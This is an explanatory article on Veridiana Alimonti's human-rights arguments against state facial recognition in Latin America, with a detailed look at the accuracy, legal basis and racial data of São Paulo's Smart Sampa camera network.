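# Veridiana Alimonti on facial recognition and biometric surveillance in Brazil and Latin America

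## Who Alimonti is and how live facial recognition works

Veridiana Alimonti is a Brazilian lawyer who works on privacy, surveillance and human rights in Latin America. She is Associate Director for Latin American Policy at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation in San Francisco. She mainly argues that states in the region use surveillance technology without the laws, controls and remedies that human rights law requires.

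Live facial recognition is a hard test of that argument. The software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted or missing people in real time. Public authorities across Brazil have adopted it. São Paulo's city government runs one such camera network, called Smart Sampa, while courts and legislators argue over what the law should allow.

### Alimonti's career and writings

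Alimonti has worked on telecommunications, media and internet policy since 2009. According to her EFF staff page, *Veridiana Alimonti*, her earlier posts included roles at two Brazilian organisations, the consumer protection institute Idec and the media rights collective Intervozes. Both are plaintiffs in a lawsuit against facial recognition in the São Paulo Metro, a case that the children's rights group Instituto Alana (2022) asked to join as a friend of the court. From 2010 to 2013 Alimonti held one of the civil society seats on the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, where government, business, academia and civil society together set guidelines for the internet in Brazil.

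Alimonti sat on the telecommunications users' committee of Anatel, the national telecoms regulator, from 2011 to 2015, according to an older biography, Necessary and Proportionate's *Veridiana Alimonti*. In 2017 she was a study visitor at the Council of Europe's data protection unit, according to GRC World Forums' speaker page, *Veridiana Alimonti*. The page also announces a talk of hers criticising the Council's draft treaty on police surveillance. She has a master's degree in economic law and a doctorate in human rights, both from the University of São Paulo. So she worked on consumer protection and telecoms regulation before she turned to police technology.

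The texts on state surveillance that carry her name include:

- December 2023: *Recent Surveillance Revelations, Enduring Latin American Issues*, on EFF's *Deeplinks Blog*. Sole author. It deals with phone tracking and spyware.
- April 2026: Alimonti's *Tackling Arbitrary Digital Surveillance in the Americas* (2026), an EFF white paper. Sole author.
- June 2026: the lawyer Federico Legal's *Acceso a la información sobre tecnologías de vigilancia estatal* (2026), a petition against Paraguay over secrecy about police facial recognition. EFF, the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC and the Center for Justice and International Law filed it jointly with Legal, and Alimonti is EFF's lawyer in the case.

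The petition went to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The commission is part of the Inter-American system, along with the American Convention on Human Rights and the court that helps apply it. Alimonti does not appear to have signed any piece specifically about the São Paulo metro or Smart Sampa. Her work is relevant to both through general legal standards, but other people have made the detailed criticisms of São Paulo.

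### From the camera to the police stop

Live facial recognition can use an ordinary camera because software does the recognition. As Legal and the other petitioners describe it, the software searches the video for faces and separates each one from the background. It then measures features such as the distance between the eyes, the shape of the nose and the structure of the jaw, and turns the result into a template, a mathematical representation of the face. In current systems a neural network usually learns which features to encode, so the numbers in a template need not correspond to anything a person could point to. A template is still biometric data, meaning a measurement of the body that can identify someone.

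The system then compares the new template with those on a watchlist, the set of stored faces it checks each passer-by against, and calculates a similarity score for each comparison. Because the score only estimates how alike two faces are, somebody has to set a match threshold, which is the score a comparison must reach before anyone acts on it.

If no score reaches the threshold, the passer-by walks on without noticing anything. The template is then kept or deleted according to the operator's rules, which an outsider can't learn by watching the camera. In 2019, TEDIC's director, Maricarmen Sequera, asked the Paraguayan authorities about storage, among other things. If a score does reach the threshold, the system raises an alert. In a system with a human check, an operator compares the new image with the stored one and judges whether they show the same person. If the operator thinks they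 do, police officers find and stop the person, then check their identity documents against the warrant or missing-person report.

Unlocking a phone with a face uses much of the same technique, but the owner has enrolled voluntarily, and the phone compares one face with one stored template to confirm a claimed identity. Live facial recognition compares one face with many, and the person need not have claimed an identity or know about the comparison. Legal and the other petitioners regard this use as substantially more intrusive. One reason is that, to find a single fugitive in a station, the software has to measure every face it detects there.

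Poor light, an awkward angle or a low-quality image can also change the score. It is easier to match a passport-style photograph of a cooperative person than a face in a crowd leaving a football stadium, which is a reason to be cautious about accuracy figures from laboratory tests.

### What the match threshold trades away

A false match is an alert that pairs a passer-by with someone else's face on the watchlist. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches because the software requires a closer likeness. But it also misses more wanted people, since a bad camera angle can push a genuine match's score below the threshold. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. Better software or images can reduce both kinds of mistake, but with the same software and images, the operator can reduce one only by increasing the other.

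The trade-off depends heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd. In an example with invented figures, a million faces pass the cameras. The system finds 90% of the wanted people and falsely matches 1 in every 100,000 others, which makes about 10 false matches.

Suppose the crowd contains 100 wanted people. The system finds 90 of them and wrongly flags about 10 other people, so about 10 of its 100 alerts are false. If the crowd contains only 10 wanted people, the system finds 9 but still wrongly flags about 10 others, because the innocent crowd is about as large as before. More than half of its roughly 19 alerts are then false, even though the software and its settings are the same.

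Let *W* be the number of wanted people in the crowd, *N* the number of others, *h* the share of wanted people whom the system finds, and *f* the share of others who trigger a false match. The share of alerts that are false is *fN* / (*fN* + *hW*). When *W* is small, even a tiny *f* can make most alerts false. A supplier of this invented system could truthfully advertise that 99.999% of innocent people pass without an alert, but a police officer answering one of the 19 alerts would still probably stop the wrong person, unless the operator had caught the mistake first.

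The table adds a stricter and a looser threshold to the same example. These figures are invented as well.

| Match threshold | Wanted people found | False matches per million passers-by | False alerts, with 100 wanted people in the crowd | False alerts, with 10 wanted people in the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 1 | 1 of 71 | 1 of 8 |
| Middle | 90% | 10 | 10 of 100 | 10 of 19 |
| Loose | 98% | 100 | 100 of 198 | 100 of about 110 |

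With 100 wanted people in the crowd, moving from the middle setting to the loose one finds 8 more of them and adds 90 false matches. Whether that is worth it depends on whom the police are looking for and what happens to the people they stop by mistake. A city might reasonably accept more false alerts when searching for an abducted child than for people who owe maintenance payments. This is a policy choice, even if it looks like a technical setting and a contractor's engineer makes it.

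A longer watchlist also produces more false matches, because each added face gives every passer-by another chance of resembling someone on it. If false matches are rare and roughly independent of one another, doubling the list roughly doubles them. In the invented example, a rate of 1 in 100,000 per passer-by with 10,000 faces on the list would require a false match rate of about one in a billion per comparison. An authority that starts with murder suspects and later adds everyone with an outstanding warrant raises the false match rate per passer-by, even if the software stays the same.

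Some people are more likely than others to be falsely matched. Someone who resembles a person on the list may set off an alert on every trip to work. Error rates can also differ between groups under the same threshold. In *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a presentation to Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, Pablo Nunes listed a higher probability of errors against Black people and residents of poor outlying districts among the technology's risks.

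The human check should remove some false matches before anyone is stopped, but this is difficult because the false matches that reach the operator are the faces the software found most alike. Sometimes the careful comparison seems to happen only after police have stopped someone. Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, reported that police stopped a man named Natan at Bonsucesso station in Rio de Janeiro. The officers eventually showed him the photograph that had led to the stop, which was of a man with a head injury, and after a tense exchange they accepted that Natan was somebody else. When asked why they had gone straight to him, they pointed to a camera across the station.

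### When the face is right and the record is wrong

Some wrongful stops are caused by a record error, meaning a wrong or outdated warrant or police record, rather than by a false match. A warrant may stay in the database after a judge has withdrawn it, or a clerk may have attached a suspect's case to the wrong person's identity number. The software then matches the face correctly and the operator confirms the match, but the police still stop someone they have no reason to stop.

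Neither a stricter threshold nor a more accurate algorithm fixes errors in the records. A more accurate algorithm may even produce more mistaken alerts, since it will find more of the people whose records are wrong. To prevent and fix these errors, courts and police have to keep the list current, and people need a quick way to get an entry corrected.

Reports of wrongful detention do not always make clear whether the system matched the wrong face or the database record was wrong. Buenos Aires used live facial recognition between 2019 and 2022 to check passers-by against Argentina's national database of fugitives, according to the London think tank Chatham House. Vladimir Garay (2019), writing for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, described how police detained Guillermo Ibarrola at the city's main bus terminal and held him for six days over a crime he had not committed. Either kind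 of error could lead to a detention like his. Anyone trying to prevent another needs to know which one occurred, and an authority that publishes only its number of arrests does not provide that information.

### How widely Brazil uses it

The main count of Brazilian projects comes from O Panóptico, a monitoring project that the Centre for Studies on Security and Citizenship (CESeC) in Rio de Janeiro has run since 2019. In September 2025 Nunes, who coordinates CESeC, put the number at 442 projects, with 87 million people potentially under surveillance, or about 43% of the population in the 2022 census. A few months earlier, *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (Rodrigues, 2025) reported at least 376 active projects as of April, based on a study by CESeC and the federal public defender's office. The difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of growth,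 because the September count may include inactive projects.

Under Projeto Panóptico's *Metodologia de monitoramento*, researchers start following a project when a public body tests, buys or receives facial recognition technology, or when a private body does so and shares its data for public security. They exclude systems that shops and banks run on their own premises. One project may cover a single stadium or the street cameras of an entire city, so 442 projects could mean very different numbers of cameras.

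The researchers class projects as "active" even if they are still out to tender and have yet to scan anyone. They class projects in litigation as not active, although a system can keep running during the dispute.

The population figure is an upper estimate of exposure among residents. Projeto Panóptico adds up the inhabitants of every municipality that uses or tests the technology in public places, counting each municipality once. The total therefore includes residents who never go near a camera and leaves out tourists who walk past one every day. This method does not measure how many faces Brazilian systems actually scan.

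### What the data protection law leaves out

Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, adopted in 2018, treats biometric data as sensitive and sets stricter conditions for handling it. However, Article 4 excludes data processing done exclusively for public security, national defence, state security or the investigation and prosecution of crimes. Police who scan a street for fugitives are therefore largely exempt, while a supermarket that scans its customers' faces for marketing has to follow the law in full.

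Article 4 leaves the excluded field to a separate law, which it requires to limit the authorities to proportionate and strictly necessary measures and to respect due process, the LGPD's general principles and the rights of the people whose data the authorities hold. Some of the LGPD also applies directly to the excluded field. The national data protection authority can issue recommendations and ask the responsible bodies for impact reports, and private companies may handle such data only under a public body's supervision.

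The separate law has been slow to come. In 2023, EFF was still working with Brazilian partners on a draft proposal for data protection in public security and law enforcement. In July 2026, a bill specifically on facial recognition cameras was awaiting a floor vote in the lower house, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026).

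The gap matters most where police have to choose how to run the system. The LGPD does not tell them who may go on a watchlist, how high to set the match threshold, how soon to delete the templates of people who match nobody, or whether to publish false matches. Someone in Natan's position who wants to know why the system flagged him cannot simply rely on the rights of access and correction he would have against a shop.

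The word "exclusively" is open to argument, because a city may use one camera network for traffic, lost children, vandalism and fugitives, and not all of this clearly falls outside the LGPD. Police must also follow the constitution, which has protected personal data as a fundamental right since 2022. Alimonti made a similar point in her 2023 review for EFF, where she discussed intelligence agents who had tracked mobile phones. She wrote that Brazil's constitutional safeguards and case law gave a solid basis for challenging the practice, even where statutes were weak. But a constitutional challenge has to go through the courts, usually after the system is already running, and a judge must then work out from broad principles the rules that a statute could have set in advance.

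Meanwhile, the federal Justice Ministry issued Ordinance 961 in 2025. *Portaria MJSP Nº961/2025 e o reconhecimento facial no Brasil*, by Lannes and Furuya, uses O Panóptico's data to examine whether state and municipal projects comply with it. An ordinance ranks below a statute, and a later minister can replace it without a vote in Congress.

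## Alimonti's case: surveillance must first pass a human rights test

Where Brazil's statutes don't cover surveillance, Alimonti turns to the American Convention on Human Rights. She argues that by joining it, Brazil and most other Latin American states have already accepted limits on surveillance. A government must show that the Convention allows surveillance before it starts watching people. In her 2026 guide for governments, Alimonti presents these limits as legal duties, not acts of goodwill.

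*Inter-American Standards and State Use of AI for Rights-Affecting Determinations* (Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara, 2024) sets out what the Convention requires when public bodies use software to make decisions about people. *Written Submission for the Office of the Special Rapporteur* (Alimonti, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) is a response to a consultation on surveillance technology by the Inter-American Commission's special rapporteur for freedom of expression. In both texts, Alimonti and her co-authors tell states to give up facial recognition. She doesn't mention facial recognition in the 2026 guide, where she sets conditions that a surveillance programme could in principle meet.

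### CAJAR v. Colombia

The guide relies mainly on a judgment that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights delivered on October 18, 2023. The victims were members of the José Alvear Restrepo Lawyers Collective (CAJAR), a Colombian human rights group that the state's intelligence services had spied on. The court found that no judge had authorised or controlled the surveillance, and that this was incompatible with the Convention.

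The judgment binds Colombia, but other parties to the Convention must take the court's interpretation into account. Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara add that national judges have to check domestic law on automated systems against that interpretation. A Brazilian judge could therefore use this ruling about Colombian intelligence agents in a case about street cameras.

Alimonti starts from the three-part test, which the court had applied to privacy in earlier cases. A state may limit the right only through a law, for a legitimate aim, and by means that are suitable, necessary and proportionate. In CAJAR the court added detail about personal data, listing as sensitive both a person's location and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. Live facial recognition yields both at once, because the operator knows where the camera is. If authorities need sensitive data, a law has to specify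 which kinds they may collect and on what grounds.

The court also required a judge's order before the state monitors communications. The judge must give reasons and limit the type, scope and duration of the surveillance. Officials must then log each step, including their legal basis, how long they will keep the material, and who viewed, changed, shared or erased it. A civilian body independent of the executive must have direct access to the files. Alimonti wants this body in addition to the judge, which makes sense because a judge sees one request at a time, while the body can look at the whole programme.

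The other safeguards concern the person under surveillance. The state should tell people afterwards that it watched them, because they cannot challenge surveillance they don't know about. People may also ask what data a public body holds about them, where it came from and who received it, and they may demand corrections. The court called this the right to informational self-determination. The procedure must be free and quick, and if officials refuse a request, a judge must be able to examine what they withheld.

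These rules would let people get errors in their records corrected and would also help with false matches. Natan, whom police in Rio stopped because of another man's photograph, could ask what the police had stored about him. Alimonti adds that the log must be kept longer than the data, so Natan could still find out about the search after the police had deleted his image.

Finally, victims need a simple and fast remedy in court, including compensation. Alimonti quotes the special rapporteur's finding that no state in the Americas had successfully prosecuted those responsible for surveillance abuses or given victims a meaningful remedy. If that is right, preventive controls matter a great deal.

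### Does a ruling about spies apply to a camera in plain view?

A city could answer that CAJAR was about agencies that secretly monitored lawyers and kept files on them, while street cameras are in plain view and police use them to carry out warrants. It could add that anyone they arrest this way learns of the match and goes before a judge.

Alimonti accepts that the ruling deals mainly with intelligence work, but she says its safeguards are "a critical baseline" for state digital surveillance and security work more broadly. She gives little argument for this claim, and it holds better for some safeguards than for others.

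The argument is strongest for the three-part test, which is older than CAJAR and applies to any interference with private life. It is nearly as strong for the right to know and correct one's data. The court said this right extends to personal data held by any public body, so someone wrongly placed on a police watchlist has a good claim even if the camera is in plain view. Alimonti is more cautious about record-keeping, writing only that the court's rules for intelligence agencies "should inspire" procedures for other security forces.

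The requirement for a judge's order is the least certain to apply to live facial recognition. In the paragraph that Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara quote, the court was discussing surveillance of communications, and a face in the street isn't a communication. But Alimonti's summary of the measures that need an order includes audiovisual recording and access to non-public databases of personal information. A lawyer could argue that live facial recognition falls into either category, since the system records video and searches a police list. A court could just as well answer that these are only examples of communications surveillance and don't cover facial recognition.

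The point about visibility is weaker than it seems, because a passer-by can see the camera but not the watchlist or the rules behind it. Alimonti adopts the special rapporteur's view that states must publish the legal framework for surveillance "both covert and overt", along with the procedures for choosing targets and the rules for keeping data. A city that published all this would have some grounds for calling its system open. The petition against Paraguay is about keeping this kind of information secret.

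### A street camera under the three-part test

Alimonti doesn't apply her 2026 guide to facial recognition, so what follows is an inference from her standards. Suppose a police camera at a station entrance compares every passing face with a list of people wanted on warrants.

The camera first needs a basis in law. Since 1986, the Inter-American Court has held that this means a law passed by an elected legislature. For surveillance, the law should also say whom the authorities may watch, how much suspicion they need, how long they may continue and who reviews them. Alimonti and colleagues object to phone interception in Colombia partly because the authorities rely on a decree and not a formal law. By the same reasoning, a ministerial order such as Brazil's Ordinance 961 wouldn't be enough. A Brazilian camera would probably fail this requirement, whether or not it worked. Congress could fix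 this by passing the statute that the LGPD calls for.

The aim is easier to defend. Arresting people wanted for violent crimes serves public order, and finding a missing child protects the child's rights. "Public security" alone is too vague, because the court wants the state to identify specific threats. The aim also limits what the police may do later. If a city justifies its cameras by the search for murder suspects, it can't quietly add people with unpaid fines to the search. It may never use the system to persecute political opponents.

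To show that the camera is suitable, the state needs evidence that it helps achieve the aim. The number of arrests is partial evidence, but police would have caught some of those people anyway, and the figure leaves out everyone they stopped by mistake.

Necessity is harder to show. Alimonti requires that no viable, less invasive alternative could achieve the same objective, so a useful camera can still fail. Whether it passes depends heavily on how the state words its objective. If the objective is to arrest fugitives, police can visit home addresses, follow up tips or watch a place where they expect a particular person. If it is to spot any fugitive who walks through the station, only a system that checks every face will do, so the camera passes almost by definition. A careful judge would probably insist on the first wording. Even then, the city could reply that the older methods catch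 fewer people, and the Inter-American Commission's version of the test compares a measure only with "equally suitable" alternatives.

The last step is proportionality in the strict sense, where a judge weighs the loss of privacy against the gain. In the earlier invented example, the system measures about a million faces to find nine fugitives. If the software discards everyone else's face templates within a second, the city will say those people have lost almost no privacy.

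The best reply to this serious argument in Alimonti's texts is that the harm goes beyond what the police do with each template. Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara treat anonymity as part of the freedom to assemble and protest, and a person who knows that cameras can identify faces may stay home from a protest even if the system deletes every template on time. They conclude that indiscriminate surveillance of physical spaces is disproportionate, citing a 2017 report by the special rapporteur, which has some authority but less than a judgment of the court.

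Alimonti and colleagues discuss a close parallel, the "reverse search", in which investigators collect data on everyone near a place and look for suspects among them. Chilean prosecutors, for example, asked telecom companies for every mobile number that had connected to towers near five Santiago metro stations, where fires marked the start of the 2019 protests. Alimonti and colleagues consider such searches disproportionate because they expose people nobody has reason to suspect.

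A street camera does this to passers-by as well. But the state's case is stronger here than in the Chilean request, because police start with named people and don't need to identify anyone else. How much stronger depends on whether they actually delete the other templates. If they keep them, they can search them later to find out who was at the station on the day of a protest.

### What a face can be linked to

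The intrusion also grows with the other data a state can connect to a face. Alimonti and colleagues worry about mobile operators that use facial recognition to verify customers, especially buyers of prepaid lines. Governments in Mexico and Paraguay proposed to make biometric data compulsory for mobile service. Civil society groups got the Mexican scheme suspended and stopped the Paraguayan one before final approval.

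The practice has spread in Brazil. In 2022 the research centre InternetLab looked at Brazilian operators and found no public statement from any of them against compulsory facial recognition, although one, Oi, didn't use it to register customers. Alimonti and colleagues want states to stop imposing such requirements. They give no example of police using an operator's photographs in a street camera system, but they worry about what becomes possible when companies hold files that tie faces to phone lines and the police are installing more facial recognition. In its post launching the 2024 report, EFF mentioned Córtex, a Brazilian surveillance system that already cross-references various state databases with poor controls.

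Alimonti and colleagues warned that the UN Cybercrime Convention authorises biometric databases without adequately protecting sensitive data, which increases the risk of discrimination. They don't cite the article they mean, and their detailed criticism is about electronic evidence. The treaty requires states, with some restrictions, to help one another gather and share such evidence for crimes that carry at least four years in prison. Alimonti and colleagues think much of the sharing between police forces would fall outside the treaty's safeguards. They urged governments to vote against the treaty, but the UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024.

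### Would a judge's order be enough?

In the 2026 guide, Alimonti would let judges authorise digital surveillance after weighing the particular case. This could amount to a ban on live facial recognition, depending on whose case the judge has to weigh.

If suspicion of the wanted person is enough, police could ask a judge for permission to look for one named suspect at one station over one weekend. The judge could consider how serious the crime is, how likely the suspect is to turn up and how many other people the cameras will scan, and could order the police to delete every face template that doesn't match. This would allow occasional use of live facial recognition, but probably not a permanent citywide network with thousands of people on its watchlist. Even if all those people have warrants against them, a judge who signs an arrest warrant hasn't considered whether the police may scan everybody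 else's face to carry it out.

If instead the judge needs grounds to suspect each person whose biometric data the system processes, live facial recognition becomes impossible, since nobody knows in advance who will walk past. Alimonti and colleagues seem closer to this second view. They want surveillance to rest on reasonable suspicion, and they reject reverse searches even though judges have often approved them. They were writing about communications data, so applying their view to facial recognition in the street is again an inference.

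An abducted child is the hardest case for the stricter view. Alimonti and colleagues would let police obtain user data before going to a judge when there is an imminent risk to life. But that exception only changes when the judge reviews the request, and it doesn't give police grounds to suspect the other people in the station.

### When a state should not adopt the technology

In the last chapter of their report, which EFF also published as a web page, Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara say the state should define the problem and set out what it knows about it before it buys a system. If the state lacks good information about the problem and the people affected, or enough data for the system to give accurate results, it isn't ready to adopt one and should consider other approaches.

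If it has both, it should carry out a human rights impact assessment together with affected communities, universities and civil society groups. Under this test, officials mustn't use the assessment to justify a choice they have already made, and people must be able to challenge its substance as well as its procedure. For a camera network, the city would at least have to consult the people who live near the cameras before signing a contract.

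Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara treat public participation as a right, in policing as much as in health or education. They say the state must show people how their contributions affected the plan. Independent experts must be able to audit the system, and a supplier's commercial secrets can't prevent this. They call technologies with significant secrets unsuitable for decisions that affect rights, a standard that alone could rule out much commercial facial recognition software. They also require meaningful human review and warn of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion over contrary evidence. For example, an operator might confirm a false match because the score was high.

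They want states to refuse altogether to use technologies that have a disproportionate impact on particular groups or reproduce the discrimination in their data. They name facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. Elsewhere they write that state use of AI for mass surveillance, "as with facial recognition technologies", is inherently disproportionate.

A better algorithm might reduce false matches of Black people, but it would not correct any bias in the records that feed the system. Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara cite the Inter-American Commission's 2021 report on Brazil, which found racial profiling in the police and the justice system. If police have pursued Black suspects more readily, the watchlist will contain more of them, and software that matched every face correctly would still pass the bias on. The fault lies partly in the warrants, which officers would enforce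 even without cameras, but cameras let police enforce a biased list much faster and on many more people.

In the passage that names facial recognition, they give no arrest figures or error rates, so they haven't shown there that any particular city's system discriminates. But they point out that when a measure may restrict the rights of a protected group, the burden of proof can shift to the authority, which then has to prove that the measure had no discriminatory purpose or effect. A city that doesn't record the race of the people it stops would find this hard to prove.

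The submission contains the clearest statement on bans. Alimonti and colleagues write that the technology's unequal impact on vulnerable groups is one of the main reasons EFF advocates "a ban on government use of face recognition systems", and they recommend that states abandon such use. Alimonti is the first-named author, so it is fair to count the position as hers.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of her argument. If facial recognition is inherently disproportionate, no impact assessment could ever approve it, and the conditions in the 2026 guide matter only for other kinds of surveillance. She could answer that the ban results from applying the test. But a government with a clear statute, a short watchlist and immediate deletion would object that proportionality depends on the particular case, as Alimonti herself writes in the guide.

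The ban she has endorsed also covers more than her strongest argument does. "Government use" includes a detective comparing one crime-scene photograph with a set of police portraits. That doesn't require scanning a crowd, so the case against it rests mostly on error, discrimination and how the police obtained the portraits.

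## São Paulo's Smart Sampa: arrests, mistakes and race

São Paulo's city government has the largest facial recognition network in Latin America and has published two detailed reports on the people its guards stop. Officials and critics mostly argue from the same numbers, so much of what each side claims can be checked.

### The city's case

By October 2026 the network had about 50,000 cameras. Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão* credited it with sending 3,629 fugitives back to prison and helping police make 6,850 arrests in the act. In November the city's *Smart Sampa ajuda GCM a localizar 300 pessoas desaparecidas na capital* put the number of missing people located at 300. The city also claimed that robberies fell by nearly 15% in 2025, according to an AFP report that Malay Mail carried in March 2026.

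The city says it has built in safeguards against mistakes. It first set the match threshold at 90% and raised it to 92% in February 2025. A score of 92% doesn't mean a 92% chance that the alert is right. When an alert comes in, an operator from the municipal guard compares the two faces, watches the video and checks that the warrant is still active in the national warrant database. A patrol car goes out only after these checks. If the guards confirm the match or can't settle who the person is, they take them to a police station, where officers can check fingerprints.

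The city says a human validates every alert and that no facial recognition error has put anyone in prison. Orlando Morando, the municipal security secretary, told AFP that "no one remained imprisoned by mistake: the people were released." ABCD Jornal's *Smart Sampa alcança a marca de 1.000 foragidos da Justiça capturados* reports that 89% of respondents in an April 2025 poll were fully in favour of the programme.

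The city says Smart Sampa stores no personal data except images linked to an ID number for a wanted or missing person. That is hard to reconcile with the city's own data protection impact report of March 2025, which allows 30 days for deleting images and biometric data that no public body has requested. When Morando demonstrated the system to AFP by uploading a photo of himself, pictures of him at various places in the city came up within seconds. Apparently the software can search for where someone has been, as well as spot wanted people as they pass.

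### Where the 8% figure comes from

AFP reported, based on the city's own data, that more than 8% of the people police arrested after Smart Sampa identified them as fugitives in its first year had to be released because of errors. Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Relatório de Transparência* covers November 21, 2024 to May 21, 2025, and its *Segundo Relatório de Transparência* covers the next six months.

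| Outcome of the stop | First report | Second report | Total | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailed | 1,153 | 1,198 | 2,351 | 91.1% |
| Released on the spot | 11 | 7 | 18 | 0.7% |
| Released at the station: warrant no longer valid | 53 | 88 | 141 | 5.5% |
| Released at the station: faulty record | 6 | 5 | 11 | 0.4% |
| Released at the station: facial recognition error | 23 | 36 | 59 | 2.3% |
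| All stops | 1,246 | 1,334 | 2,580 | 100% |

Police stopped 2,580 people and released 211 of them (8.2%) at the station. Record errors led to 152 of those releases, and in these cases the software had usually found the right face. False matches account for roughly the other 59, or about one stop in 44. Citing 8% as the software's error rate therefore overstates it more than threefold.

The 59 isn't an exact count of false matches either. The city's category covers twins, lookalikes and poor reference photographs, but also people who had no valid identity document on them. Some of the 18 people whom guards released on the spot were also false matches, because their documents showed they were somebody else. Others had court papers cancelling the warrant. The city doesn't say how many were in each group. If all 18 were false matches, the share would rise to 3%.

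False matches became more common during the year. According to the first report, the higher threshold had worked, with 17 of the 23 errors coming before the change and 6 after it. In the next six months, with the threshold at 92% throughout, there were 36. The city attributes the increase to the growth of the watchlist from about 80,000 faces to 172,000 and to the many cameras it had added. A longer list would be expected to produce more false matches, and the increase undid the benefit of the higher threshold.

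None of these figures gives the software's error rate. Calculating it would require knowing how many faces the cameras scan and how many alerts the operators dismiss, and the reports don't give either number. The same figures could come from a poor algorithm with careful operators or a good algorithm with careless ones. The reports also don't show how many wanted people pass the cameras undetected.

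### Two wrongful arrests

In December 2025 an 80-year-old retiree spent hours under arrest because Smart Sampa had misidentified him as a rapist, AFP reported. He isn't one of the 59 because he was arrested after the period covered by the second report.

The other case began at a public health clinic, where police arrested a man on a warrant from 2018. The city celebrated the arrest in a video on its YouTube channel. At a hearing the next day, a judge noticed that the man had already been serving his sentence under an open regime while the old warrant remained in force. The man was applying for a job as a driver when colleagues saw the video. Miguel (2026), in *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros*, retells the case from an investigation by the news outlet Núcleo Jornalismo.

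The clinic case also suggests that the total of 211 may be too low, because it includes only people whom police released at the station. This man was still in custody the next day, and the city could well have counted someone like him as a successful arrest.

Nobody involved accepted responsibility for the old warrant. The city says outdated warrants are the judiciary's problem. The state's lawyers blamed the national database run by the National Council of Justice and argued that the officers had only acted on Smart Sampa's alert. São Paulo's state court still held the state liable and awarded the man R$5,000. According to Miguel, the court treated the video as serious but played down the time he had spent in custody.

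The city has a point, because its guards can't correct a court's records. But it chose to connect thousands of cameras to those records, and it relies on arrests to get them corrected. Under its procedure, someone with an apparently active warrant has to go to the station so that police can read the court file and ask for an update. Half of the invalid warrants, 71 of 141, were for unpaid child maintenance, and many of those people may have paid. For a debt like that, the city could have someone read the court file before sending a patrol car. A few debtors would get away in the meantime, but that seems a minor drawback.

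### Why rates from elsewhere in Brazil look so much worse

Other Brazilian error rates are far higher. In a 2019 trial at Rio de Janeiro's Maracanã stadium, police stopped 11 people, 7 of whom had been misidentified. With so few stops, the underlying error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 90%.

The study by the Federal Public Defender's Office and CESeC, the research centre behind O Panóptico, found that more than half of police stops prompted by facial recognition in Brazil involved misidentifications, according to The Brasilians' *Risks of Facial Recognition Technologies*. In a separate survey, CESeC collected 24 cases of failure between 2019 and April 2025.

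The best known of the 24 cases is that of João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old Black personal trainer. In April 2024, military police took him out of the stands during a state championship final in Aracaju, the capital of Sergipe. They searched him roughly in a side room and checked his documents before telling him that the stadium's system had misidentified him as a fugitive. Bastos described this on social media, and after the outcry the state government suspended police use of the technology. By then the police had reportedly used it to detain more than ten people.

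The gap between "more than half" and São Paulo's 2.3% doesn't show that Smart Sampa is over twenty times better. São Paulo's figure covers stops that guards made after an operator had thrown out the alerts that looked wrong. A system without a careful operator would turn more of its bad alerts into stops. The systems also differ in software, threshold, watchlist and the number of wanted people who pass the cameras. The 24 cases can't be used to calculate a rate, because they are a collection of known failures with no count of the stops that went well.

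São Paulo's figures come from the authority that runs the system and decides how to classify each mistake. Researchers looking for failures, meanwhile, are likely to hear of the worst ones. Smart Sampa probably makes fewer mistaken stops than the early trials did, but these data can't show how many fewer.

### Race: the software, the warrants and the missing data

People who call Smart Sampa racist may mean that the software makes more mistakes with Black faces, that cameras and warrants affect Black people and poor districts more, or that this particular system treats people unequally. The evidence differs for each claim.

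There is evidence that some facial analysis software makes more errors with Black faces, but the examples in the Brazilian debate are old. Miguel cites 2018 research from the MIT Media Lab that found error rates of up to 34.7% for Black women and below 1% for white men. That research tested software that classifies faces as male or female, which is a different task from matching a face to a watchlist. The Public Defender's Office and CESeC cite international studies of identification in which some error rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Indigenous and Asian people than for white people. Those results date from before 2021, and the size of the gap varies a lot between algorithms. The transparency reports contain no test of how São Paulo's software performs on the faces of the city's residents, which is what matters here.

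The case that policing is uneven is stronger, though it has more to do with warrants than cameras. Miguel writes that a study by the Institute for the Defence of the Right to Defence, a Brazilian legal group, found that Black people were up to four times as likely as white people to be stopped by police. If that bias carries over into warrants, it also affects Smart Sampa's arrests. AFP reported that most Smart Sampa arrests took place in outlying neighbourhoods and that many of those detained were migrants from poorer regions.

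Just over half of the 40,000 cameras in the second report (20,413) were in the centre and the west, which includes some of the richest districts, so the cameras don't cluster on the poor outskirts. One likely reason is that half the cameras are private ones that businesses, apartment blocks and households connect to the system. The two police stations that received the most people, Brás/Belém and Bom Retiro, are also close to the centre and together took in about a quarter of those jailed.

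No one knows whether Smart Sampa itself is biased, because the city has no record of race for about 54% of the people jailed in the first year. In the second report, 354 of the 606 people with a recorded race (58%) were Black or mixed-race, but another 592 had no recorded race. The true share would be 30% if all 592 were white and 79% if all were Black or mixed-race. Even an exact figure wouldn't show whether the system is biased, because it would depend on who had warrants.

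The data on mistakes are worse still, with race missing for 36 of the 59 people released after a facial recognition error. The other entries come from the warrant, so after a false match they describe the wanted person, not the person guards stopped. Even if every warrant listed race, someone would still have to record the race of the people actually stopped.

Morando told AFP that "Smart Sampa has no prejudice" and that the city doesn't arrest people because of their colour. But software can make more mistakes with one group even if nobody intends to discriminate, and the city's own impact report lists discrimination in facial recognition among the programme's risks.

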